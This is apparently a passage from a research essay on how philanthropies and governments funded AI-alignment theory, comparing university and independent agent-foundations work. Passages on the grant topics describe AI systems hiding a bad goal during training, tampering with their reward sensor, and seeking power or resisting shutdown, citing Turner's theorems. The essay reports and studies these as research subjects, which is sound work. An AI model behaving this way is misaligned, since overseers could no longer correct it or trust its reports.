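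Marginal Revolution's economics blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduced the abstract of an earlier draft. According to that abstract, moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting award of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the costs of switching as large.

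Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A call can therefore be good value even if researchers barely change what they study, as long as it attracts strong ones who were already working close to the topic.

The same price probably doesn't apply to theoretical computer science or philosophy. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and newly trained staff, while a theorist mostly needs time. But a theorist who takes up logical uncertainty also gives up referees who know the old subject, and few referees know the new one. Theorists also need grants less. A tenured philosopher can write papers without one, so a grant large enough to make up for switching may still not be tempting. The pattern that researchers closest to a topic respond first should still hold.

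### Freedom, and the need for money

A funder can also give researchers money and let them choose what to study. In *Incentives and creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute, a private American funder, supports selected biologists for years at a time and leaves them free to change projects.

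Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records most resembled those of the institute's investigators, then compared how much each group changed. If, for example, the investigators went from two highly cited papers a year to four while the comparison group went from two to three, the programme's estimated effect would be one extra paper a year, not two. Azoulay and colleagues found that the investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and that the investigators' research moved in ways that suggested they were exploring new subjects.

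The comparison can't fully correct for the institute's judgement, since its reviewers may have spotted people with new ideas they had not yet published. The lesson also applies differently to theorists, because a tenured professor with no laboratory already has much of the freedom the institute provides. Among theorists, flexible money should make the most difference to a student or recent graduate who would otherwise have to take a job on someone else's project. The biologists also chose their own subjects, and CHAI's core support gave Critch similar freedom to finish his theorem about program games.

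*The art of getting funded* uses interviews to compare experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, who grew more dependent on outside grants as university budgets shrank. It reports that the physicists developed strategies for choosing among funders and for adapting their research, and that the adaptation affected the quality and originality of their work. These strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and others. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, a similar study of biomedical researchers, found that they felt considerable pressure to adapt what they worked on, though some felt it much more than others.

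The study of physicists is meant to apply to fields that need a lot of resources, which excludes most philosophy and much of theoretical computer science. An experimental physicist who loses every grant may have to stop, while a game theorist loses students and travel but can keep proving theorems. In theoretical fields, the pressure to follow grant money is therefore likely to fall more on doctoral students and postdocs, whose salaries depend on the grant, than on the professors who apply for it.

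Even where money matters more, targeting a topic may not be enough. Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* concludes that funders who want to alter research directions will probably also have to change some of the other conditions that influence researchers. It suggests that some funding calls should actively encourage exploratory work, and that flexible grants may let researchers follow a promising new direction.

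### Two calls from Open Philanthropy

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals of up to $1 million over two years for projects "working with deep learning systems". Anyone inside or outside a university could apply. Applicants had to choose one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the feedback people give to AI systems, working out what happens inside neural networks, and making AI truthful and honest.

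None of MIRI's core topics was on the list, and a theorem about ideal reasoners would not have fit any of the topics that were. The closest topic was the risk that a neural network might learn an undesirable goal, behave well during training, and pursue the goal once deployed. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar problem, in which parts of an agent work against the whole, but applicants would have had to study it in neural networks.

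When Open Philanthropy published a draft and asked for feedback, it said it was open to almost any change except adding or removing research directions, so researchers' comments were unlikely to change which directions were included. The grant terms also suited short projects better than new fields. Open Philanthropy did not plan to renew the grants, though it might invite the best grantees to apply for larger and longer ones, and it required a progress report every six months.

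Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients, 19 of them at academic institutions, who received a total of $14,459,002, an average of about $600,000. Good Ventures' record of the same awards (2022) gives a higher total, $16,604,737, and includes at least two more recipients. The grants show that academics would accept safety funding for work on neural networks, but most of the topics were already active areas of machine learning.

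Dylan Hadfield-Menell was best known for assistance games, but he received his award under the heading "truthful and honest AI". The call may have drawn him to a new subject. He may also have picked the heading that best fitted his existing plans, since Open Philanthropy set the headings.

Open Philanthropy's next large technical call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was broader, covering 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. A first application took only 300 words, and new professors could ask for money to start a laboratory. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew.

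Agent foundations was eligible this time. *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's detailed guide to the 21 areas, includes research on the nature of agency and intelligence. The example questions are how to identify an agent, which kinds of superintelligent mind would be coherent or would stay the same after examining themselves, and whether an AI system represents its goals separately from its beliefs. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult subjects, and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals that connected to experiments.

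Open Philanthropy also discouraged people from applying. It warned that it would set a high bar because work in this area had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because its own staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones. It recommended that anyone with a second option choose that instead.

No other funder has said so plainly that tractability counted against this kind of research. Open Philanthropy used almost the same words about new language model designs that would be easier to understand, which is an engineering problem, so its warning was not aimed at mathematics. It also welcomed theory about neural networks, such as why they generalise well to new situations, as long as researchers checked their assumptions against real networks. One of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds was estimating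 the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves once in a billion uses, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

The call's requirement for a strong record made it hard to bring new people to agency research. A game theorist new to the subject would have had to compete with specialists, under a heading that discouraged applications. Open Philanthropy was therefore offering to fund agency research after others had made progress on it, while keeping most of its money for newcomers to other topics.

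### A call written for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took nearly the opposite approach. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. That was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before.

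UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". In *Our priority research areas*, it groups the questions by academic discipline, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own field.

Several questions close to MIRI's appear under established names in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. It covers games between programs that can read each other's code, and refers applicants to the open problems that Critch and colleagues published in 2022. Other questions are about bounded rationality and which definition of equilibrium suits AI systems that can make credible commitments. The list also mentions work that uses imperfect recall to represent an AI system that is only partly aware of its situation, like the driver in the absent-minded driver problem, who doesn't know which exit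 he has reached.

Induction was eligible too. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes a question based on the work of Vadim Kosoy, whom a commenter on Dewey's essay had suggested as an adviser. Solomonoff's ideal predictor favours simple hypotheses, but no computer can run it. The question is whether researchers can find another way of writing hypotheses that also favours simple ones but lets an agent work out its best plan in polynomial time. For example, the time might grow with the cube of a hypothesis's length. Going from 50 bits to 100 would then multiply the time by eight, compared with about a quadrillion if the time doubled with every extra bit.

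Another question concerns an agent that can run computations internally and must learn the unknown program that governs them. This is close to logical uncertainty, because the agent is uncertain about the result of a computation as well as about the outside world. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on this question and presented it as a way to understand AI systems that already call other models and run code.

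UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners including OpenAI had raised total funding to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

One award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They plan to study how to balance an AI system's usefulness with its safety, and how designers might shape its behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets. Both are experts in how rules and information affect people's choices, and UK AISI's list of economics questions had cited their papers from 2005 and 2019. Moving to AI safety was a small change for them, partly because UK AISI had described the problem in economic terms. Describing a problem in terms researchers already use is another way to deal with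 the switching costs that Myers measured, and it is probably much cheaper than paying economists to learn a new field.

Two awards at Stanford follow the same pattern. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy on a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Another project, led by the statistician John Duchi, is about what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Both apply mathematics to learning systems, as one would expect from the professors' departments, and neither starts from MIRI's idealised reasoner.

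It is too early to know whether these researchers will keep working on AI. An economist with one grant may write two papers about AI and then return to studying auctions. UK AISI had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year, although UK AISI expects to make other academic grants.

### The 2026 call on networks of agents

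In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a joint fund for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents that belong to different people and companies. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes two tiers of grants, one of up to $300,000 and the other of up to $1 million, with awards due in autumn 2026.

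Two of its four areas come closest to agent foundations. One covers how collective abilities emerge and grow in a population of interacting agents, how such networks fail, and how to detect dangerous properties of the whole population. The other covers the systems that agents will use to establish identity, reputation and commitment. Commitment is central to the theory of program games, but the funders wanted researchers to stress-test the protocols that make it possible. The remaining two areas are realistic test environments and methods for monitoring agents in use. A proof about two idealised programs would fit only if the applicant could connect it to such a system.

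| Call | Money | Closest questions to agent foundations | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $14.5 million to $16.6 million awarded | Networks that learn the wrong goal | Deep learning systems only |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million planned | The nature of agency; coherence and stability of goals | High bar and a strong record |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Over £27 million awarded | Program games, bounded rationality, computable induction | A link to preventing harm from misaligned AI |
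| CAIF and partners, 2026 | Up to $10 million offered | Collective abilities of agent networks; commitment | Many agents with different owners |

### What CAIF's grants paid for

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has made few enough grants of its own to classify one by one. Apart from the money for FOCAL and Foerster's lab, it lists ten grants up to December 2024 and five more in a later list. The table sorts these fifteen by the year the work began and by its main method.

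| Main method | Began in 2023 | Began in 2024 | Began in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Halpern, $123,682; Barfuss, €172,000 | Gerstgrasser and Parkes, $140,000; Procaccia, $233,264 | None |
| Agents trained in simulated games | Hadfield-Menell, $134,175; Khan, £10,000 | Vinitsky, $150,974 | None |
| Tests or uses of current AI systems, mostly language models | Jaques and Levine, $450,000 | Chakraborty and Wellman, $347,424; Kleiman-Weiner, $293,574; Doshi-Velez, $213,707 | Taylor, £74,344; Hatz, 639,830 Swedish kronor |
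| Human judgement or policy | None | Gerstenberg and Sadigh, $500,000 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 373,000 kronor |

The mix of CAIF's grants moved from theory towards current AI systems. Theory accounted for two of the five grants that began in 2023, two of the seven in 2024 and none of the three in 2025, while work on current systems accounted for one, three and two. Grants for current systems were also larger. The four made in dollars averaged about $326,000, compared with about $166,000 for the three theory grants made in dollars. This difference is poor evidence of what CAIF valued more, because computing and human participants add expenses that a proof doesn't have.

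The trend rests on very few grants. CAIF had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not described by July, and the trend would reverse if all four were for theory. Some projects also fit two rows, such as the one by Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes of Harvard, who planned both theory and learning methods. Spending on theory did not fall between 2023 and 2024, so the change came mainly from new money for language models.

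None of the theory grants was for a problem specific to MIRI's agenda. Gerstgrasser and Parkes studied Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond. For example, a trading platform might commit to charging sellers a high or a low fee, and a seller might respond by staying small or investing.

| Payoffs (platform, seller) | Seller stays small | Seller invests |
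|---|---|---|
| High fee | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Low fee | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |

The platform earns more from a high fee whatever the seller does. The seller expects this and stays small, which leaves them with payoffs of 2 and 1. If the platform can commit to the low fee, the seller invests and both get 3. The Harvard project looked for ways to find strategies to commit to when the players are learning systems. Results about program games also depend on commitment, but this kind of commitment doesn't require players to read each other's code.

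Ariel Procaccia, also at Harvard, studied how an AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. The system would learn each person's preferences by inverse reinforcement learning. One method of combining those preferences multiplies the members' utilities instead of adding them. Suppose policy A gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and policy B gives each of them 4. A has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but B has the higher product, 16 to 9. If the second person now reports her utilities on a scale ten times as large, the sums become 19 for A and 44 for B, so B now has the higher sum. The products become 90 and 160, so B still has the higher product. Multiplying therefore doesn't require a comparison of how strongly different people feel, whereas the weighted sums in Critch's work at CHAI do.

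The language model grants started from abilities researchers could observe. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine planned a benchmark for negotiation, deception and moral reasoning in conversation. Max Kleiman-Weiner's project is about whether self-interested agents develop norms for sharing a common resource, such as a fishery, and how much talking to each other helps. Mia Taylor's grant went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Oesterheld once worked. She asked whether examples of spite in a model's training data make the model more likely to become spiteful in later training.

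CAIF's list doesn't show why the mix changed. The foundation may have come to prefer experiments, or more applicants may have proposed them once capable language models were easy to use. A list of the rejected proposals would help distinguish these explanations. FOCAL also began testing language models in these years, although its founding gifts had named decision theory and game theory. This suggests researchers would have moved in this direction without a funder's instructions.

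Hadfield-Menell's grant paid for a contest in which entrants trained agents to cooperate with partners the agents had never met. Contests are a cheap way to draw attention to a problem, and this one's $10,000 prize pool attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams, or about $15 per submission. The contest shows that a small sum can get many people to work on a problem for a few weeks when the task is clear and a computer can score it, but no one has found a way to score a theory of logical counterfactuals.

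### Halpern and Wellman before and after

Joseph Halpern's grant was for work on defining intention. He wanted the definition to cover a group's shared intention too, which depends on what each member believes the others intend to do. He also planned to study how agents could signal their intentions and punish those whose signals prove false.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the second problem. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points a round and mutual defection gives 1, while a player who promises to cooperate and then defects gets 5, a gain of 2. If the partner detects half of all lies and answers each one it detects with n rounds of defection, the liar loses 2 points in each of those rounds, for an average loss of n per lie. Two rounds of punishment cancel the gain, and three make lying a net loss on average.

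Halpern worked on closely related questions long before CAIF existed. His work with Rafael Pass on "translucent" players dealt with opponents who may detect a player's intentions. In 2018, he and Kleiman-Weiner, who later received a CAIF grant himself, published formal definitions of intention and blame. The grant extended this work to groups and to deliberate signals, a real but small change. The grant's size is consistent with this, since $123,682 over two or three years is about $41,000 to $62,000 a year, at most roughly the average in FLI's 2015 round.

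Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, is known for using simulations to analyse games too complicated to solve on paper. Open Philanthropy funded him in 2022 under its heading for measuring and forecasting risks. In 2024, CAIF funded him and Mithun Chakraborty to measure how cooperative AI agents are, based on the results they achieve as well as how much they care about others, so an agent that means well but negotiates badly would get a low score.

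Wellman's subject changed more than Halpern's, because his new project includes language models, but his approach stayed the same. He had measured the behaviour of artificial agents before either grant, and both funders paid him to measure something that worried them. This fits what Myers found in biomedicine, where targeted money attracted productive researchers to topics close to their existing work. Neither professor took up a problem that only MIRI had been working on.

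### Doctoral fellows

Students should be easier to move to new questions, since they have not yet built a career on one topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began funding them directly in 2025. Its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) introduces 16 fellows chosen from 177 applicants. Staff and outside experts judged applicants partly on their "dedicated interest" in problems that involve several agents.

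Most of the fellows already had ties to the field. Six had an adviser named on an earlier CAIF grant, including two of Conitzer's students. Three more worked with Russell or at CHAI, and another was a research engineer at CAIF. Their topics range from democratic decision-making with AI to deception between language models, and few are close to agent foundations. The closest is Nathaniel Sauerberg's work on how dealings between AI systems could differ from those between people. UK AISI lists a paper by him and Oesterheld among earlier research on program games.

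Sauerberg had been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk and a visitor at FOCAL before he received the fellowship. If philanthropy influenced his choice of subject, it was probably through those earlier visits, when a few months' support could introduce a student to a question and the people working on it.

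## Which problems found no university home, and who paid for them instead?

Four parts of MIRI's agenda attracted few university groups: logical uncertainty, reasoning about successors, induction by an agent inside its own world, and updateless decision theory. Academics had touched on all of them, in some cases decades before MIRI existed, but seldom as a lasting programme with several professors and a supply of students. To start one, a professor would need a question precise enough to answer, a journal or conference whose referees could judge the answer, and students who could expect jobs afterwards. The problems differ in which of these they lack. Independent researchers kept working on the problems, many with money from Jaan Tallinn.

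### What a professor would need

Logical uncertainty has a long academic history. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed, roughly, that a person's probabilities need only fit the inferences she has actually made, so she can be 60% confident of a theorem until she finds the proof. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman developed a related theory for reasoners with limited resources. Academics also review work on the topic, and in 2017 a conference on rationality and knowledge accepted a short version of MIRI's paper on logical induction.

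The subject still lacks a good measure of partial success. A learning theorist would want to know how many bad bets on the digits of π an agent makes before its prices settle near ten cents, and logical induction gives no useful limit. If someone proved a limit of 10,000 bad bets in the first million, a student could try to lower it to 1,000. Much of theoretical computer science advances through improvements like this, which students can finish within a doctorate.

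Reasoning about successors raises precise questions. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when a logician takes a formal system, adds the statement that the system is consistent, and repeats the step with the stronger system that results. Each system in the chain can prove the consistency of the one before it. A program approving its successor would need to do the same for a system at least as strong as its own, which Gödel's theorem obstructs. Logicians still study such chains, and specialists in software verification publish work on proof checkers that check themselves. Those specialists were the audience for the HOL paper that Open Philanthropy's reviewer admired. But a student trained in these methods would probably be drawn away from the original problem and into verification jobs, because AI developers decide whether to release a new model by testing it, not by proving it acceptable.

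The natural field for studying induction by an embedded agent is the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In 2016 Jan Leike, then a doctoral student in Canberra, worked with two MIRI researchers on agents like AIXI that must predict one another. They gave the agents an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. With this device, each agent could include the others among the possibilities it considered, which AIXI can't do. The device can't be built, but limited versions can approximate it.

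Researchers have not agreed on what would count as a solution when there is no boundary between agent and world. Progress has come from isolating smaller problems that do have a boundary. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies one such problem, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. A cleaning robot that hides dirt under a rug exploits a badly chosen reward, while one that rewires its dirt sensor tampers with the reward process. The robot can tamper only because the sensor is part of the same world as the dirt. The paper treats this as one of the problems of embedded agency, but a reader needs to know only reinforcement learning and causal diagrams to follow it.

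Updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow whichever policy looked best before it received any evidence. Suppose a reliable forecaster tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks for $100. If it lands heads, she pays $10,000, but only to people she predicts would have paid her after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after the coin lands tails, when paying only costs it $100.

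Philosophers know this conflict between plans and later choices well. In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen defended "resolute" agents, who carry out their plans even when they no longer want to. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares on a closely related theory, so a philosopher could build a career on the subject. The harder part is mathematical. If the forecaster uses a remote digit of π instead of a coin, an agent that pays when the digit is odd must act on the probability it would have assigned before calculating the digit. It must also consider what would follow if its program gave a different answer than it does. Updateless decision theory therefore needs theories of logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals, and a doctoral student can't wait for both to be developed.

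### Marcus Hutter's grant in Canberra

One professor, Hutter, did ask a funder for money to work on embedded agents. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave out another $2 million of Elon Musk's donation in ten grants for research on artificial general intelligence. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the recipients, all at universities or colleges. Hutter, who invented AIXI, received a grant of $276,000 at the Australian National University, tied for the largest of the ten.

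In his proposal, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), he says his own theory lacked "a theory of agents embedded in the real world". An agent like AIXI does not reliably model itself, allow for other agents, or explore safely, and it offers no good way to specify human values. MIRI's researchers had complained about much the same things.

Over the next two years Hutter and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, made the most progress on safe exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) is about agents that are guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, an agent with this guarantee has to keep trying everything,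 because something it has not tried recently might have become the best option.

Suppose each visit to an unexplored place carries a 1% risk of destruction. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 visits and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the visits never stop, making them rarer only delays its destruction. Cohen and colleagues proved that any given event, including the agent's destruction, will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. Their theorem assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because it must have lost much of its ordinary freedom. The problem is also easy to miss under the usual definition of success, which counts a trapped agent as optimal if nothing it could do would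 help.

A companion paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), describes a more cautious agent. The agent keeps just enough of its most likely theories of the world for their combined probability to exceed a chosen threshold, then picks the plan with the best worst case under those theories. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor. The table gives an invented example with a familiar plan and a new one.

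| Theory of the world | Agent's probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the theories values the new plan at 0.78 and adopts it. An 85% pessimistic agent keeps only theories A and B. The new plan's worst case under those two is 0.8, so this agent adopts it too. A 95% pessimistic agent must also keep C, which lowers the worst case to 0, so it stays with the familiar plan.

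Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the one to cause a given kind of event for the first time, even if its designers can't define the event. In the long run it also does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. But the agent requires far too much computation to build, as they concede, and it avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones. It also does its calculations outside the world it is thinking about, so the work makes no progress on the problem of an agent that models itself.

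The FLI grant may not have paid for any of this. Cohen and colleagues credit an Open Philanthropy scholarship and the Australian Research Council, as does *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group. The Australian grant's number dates it to 2015, three years before FLI's award. Public money was therefore already available for this kind of theory, at least to its founder.

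### Alexander Turner's doctorate at Oregon State

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Turner from early 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University working on ways to penalise an AI system for side effects. It gave him $30,000 for tuition and living costs in January 2020 and another $30,000 in 2021, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021). Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated him, doubted that work on side effects would solve the main problems in AI safety. The fund's *September 2020* (2020) reprints his reasons for backing Turner anyway. Turner had taught himself the mathematics, published his ideas early and asked for criticism, and researchers whom Habryka trusted liked the results. Habryka wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the first grant, or at least not one that large.

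Turner's best-known theorems are about power. In a simple case, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Across all possible rankings of the ten outcomes, being switched off comes first in one tenth, so an agent that acts optimally stays on under the other nine tenths. Turner and his co-authors proved general versions of this result for environments with a similar symmetry, where one choice leaves more outcomes open than another. MIRI's researchers had long argued informally that agents with very different goals would seek resources and resist shutdown, and the theorems put part of that argument in a form that machine learning referees could check.

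The theorems count every ordering of the outcomes equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random, and trained systems do not act optimally. If training usually produced systems that ranked shutdown highly when someone asked for it, the nine-tenths figure would be a poor predictor of their behaviour. In a later grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Habryka regretted the "overly academic/formal presentation", which had led people to overestimate what the theorems showed. He thought Turner regretted it too. Habryka had often seen the same problem in work meant to make the field look legitimate.

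The fund's grants plausibly did more to support Turner's doctorate than to produce the theorems. He and his co-authors posted a first version of the paper in December 2019, a month before the grant for research on power-seeking, though the 2019 grant may have paid for some of the time he spent on it. The fund later added $31,500 to his fellowship at CHAI, then approved $220,000 for a year of independent research, mostly on what happens inside trained neural networks. Like Cohen, Turner had approached a question from agent foundations through reinforcement learning, a field with conferences, supervisors and employers.

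### Tallinn's money in 2025

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants from Tallinn. About $1.8 million, or 5%, went to independent groups and individuals who clearly work on agent foundations. Three universities received about $580,000 directly. The table gives the sums in thousands of dollars, split among SFF's three tracks and its synthetic mean recommender.

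| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 | 593 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 258 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two grants | 43 | 161 | 0 | 40 | 244 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 0 | 63 | 202 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 | 140 |
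| Live Theory | 69 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| **Independent total** | **703** | **750** | **0** | **342** | **1,795** |
| Oxford | 0 | 12 | 154 | 144 | 311 |
| Cornell | 0 | 0 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Toronto | 48 | 36 | 17 | 0 | 101 |
| **University total** | **48** | **48** | **341** | **144** | **582** |

The independents work on several kinds of theory. Wentworth and Lorell study whether different minds would summarise the world with the same concepts. Payor found a simpler substitute for Löb's theorem in some proofs that programs will cooperate. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, works on learning theory for agents whose models can't contain the whole world. Live Theory fits least well because it is also about how AI might change the way people do theory. Leaving it out would lower the total to $1.67 million.

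None of the university grants was for agent foundations. Oxford's went to its AI policy group and Cornell's to Angelina Wang's laboratory for responsible AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) identifies the Toronto recipient as Zhijing Jin's laboratory, which shares the grant with Rada Mihalcea's language research group at the University of Michigan. It also estimates that another $15 million would have added $460,000 for these groups, and the published list names no other university.

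Independent theorists had broader support than MIRI or PIBBSS, both of which relied almost entirely on the Freedom Track. The theorists received nearly a tenth of the synthetic mean recommender's money, about twice their share of the whole round. But they received nothing from the Fairness Track, which supplied more than half of the universities' money. The evaluators who favored agent foundations were mostly not the ones who favored university laboratories.

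These totals depend on what counts. Six other recipients have some connection to the subject:

- MIRI ($1,607,000) had closed its agent foundations programme.
- PIBBSS ($1,014,000) supports researchers from many sciences.
- The Alignment of Complex Systems group ($706,000) studies how AI systems and people interact. It is also a doubtful case for the university column, because it has a home at Charles University in Prague but receives its money through a nonprofit.
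- Timaeus ($276,000) uses mathematics to study how neural networks develop during training.
- The Topos Institute ($220,000) develops mathematics for describing complicated systems.
- The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience ($82,000) was a new home for David Manheim's work on policy and biological risks when Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, reported a grant to him.

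Counting all six doubtful recipients in full would raise the total for agent foundations to $5.7 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which estimates that about $29 million of the round went to AI, averages the lowest and highest possible figures for doubtful cases. Doing so here would give $3.7 million, which is too high because the largest doubtful recipient had stopped working on agent foundations. Three quarters of the money for these six was also conditional on matching donations, compared with 4% for the clear cases.

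The university column also has doubtful cases. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $141,000 for its work with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley. Including these two grants raises the university total to $1.44 million, but neither funded theory.

### Two earlier rounds

The two rounds before this one look very different, so relying on a single round can be misleading. The amounts below include advances that exceeded the final recommendation, since recipients kept the difference.

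| Round | Independent agent foundations | Paid directly to universities |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $1,079,000 | $1,083,000 |
| 2024 | $103,000 | $1,679,000 |
| 2025 | $1,803,000 | $582,000 |

For 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also lists awards from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn largely funded. The independent figure consists of $713,000 for Orthogonal, which tries to define a safe goal mathematically; $266,000 for Payor; and $100,400 for a project called "Jha Agent Foundations Research". Nearly all the university money was $1 million that Tallinn gave on his own initiative to the MIT group of Max Tegmark, another of FLI's founders.

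In 2024 the only clear case was the Eisenstat programme. Seven universities, including Berkeley, Brown and Cambridge, received money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Fairness Track had recommended 92% of this university funding, excluding a large advance to a philosophy laboratory at the Australian National University. The groups studied subjects including AI governance and the social effects of machine learning.

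Over the three rounds, universities received about $3.3 million and independent agent foundations research about $3 million. Tallinn's money could therefore reach universities, but it rarely went to a university group working on any of the four neglected problems. The grant lists include only successful applicants, so they don't show whether any such groups applied and were turned down.

### Offers, interest and independence

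A lack of offers explains part of the neglect. The largest calls were mostly for other subjects, and no one gave a university anything close to CHAI's first $5.5 million for work on logical uncertainty or successors. But there were smaller offers. FLI's 2018 call was open to theorists, and besides Hutter's grant it provided $78,289 for James Miller of Smith College to write a guide to utility functions for researchers on general AI. The two grants made up 18% of the round. The Long-Term Future Fund has also paid for doctorates, including $250,000 for Amon Elders to study AI safety and $90,000 for Chad DeChant to finish his at Columbia after his new adviser could not find the money. A professor could probably have found support for one interested student, but had no obvious place to apply for money to hire five people.

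Some academics may not have wanted to work on these problems, but it is hard to tell a lack of interest from a shortage of people who could understand the work. The fund gave Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged little with her main research programme, and Bergal and colleagues report that he had found no one who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied on references and on the quality of her comments elsewhere. A university hiring committee would have the same difficulty and less reason to make the effort. Yet academics did use her work when it answered a question they already had, as when Cohen and Hutter cited her 2019 proof about agents that learn from an expert in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

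Independent work also had attractions. Soares had said openly that MIRI sought problems poorly suited to academia. Adam Shimi moved from theoretical computer science to independent research with a $60,000 grant from the same fund. Habryka wrote in 2020 that several authors had told him that, during peer review, they removed their papers' most important contributions to AI safety or added simulations with obvious results. He gave no names and was already sceptical of research close to ordinary machine learning. Still, the complaint fits the four problems well, since a simulation adds little to a theorem about ideal reasoners. Some independent researchers object that fellowships for doctoral students still require a willing professor.

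Habryka's rule of thumb was to pay independent researchers 30% less than an industry salary. On that basis, Turner was offered $220,000 for one year, after grants of about $30,000 as a student. But the money was less dependable than a salary. Bergal and colleagues record that Shimi later needed another $17,355 because he was short of funds. Of the independents who received SFF money in 2025, only the Eisenstat programme had been on the 2024 list. Payor received $266,000 in 2023, nothing in the next round, and $210,000 in 2025.

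The appeal of independence best explains why people already committed to these problems stayed outside universities. It is a weaker explanation for professors who had never considered the problems, because no funder made them a large, lasting offer. The $1.8 million that independents received in 2025 would have paid for four doctoral students for five years, assuming each student cost $90,000 a year.
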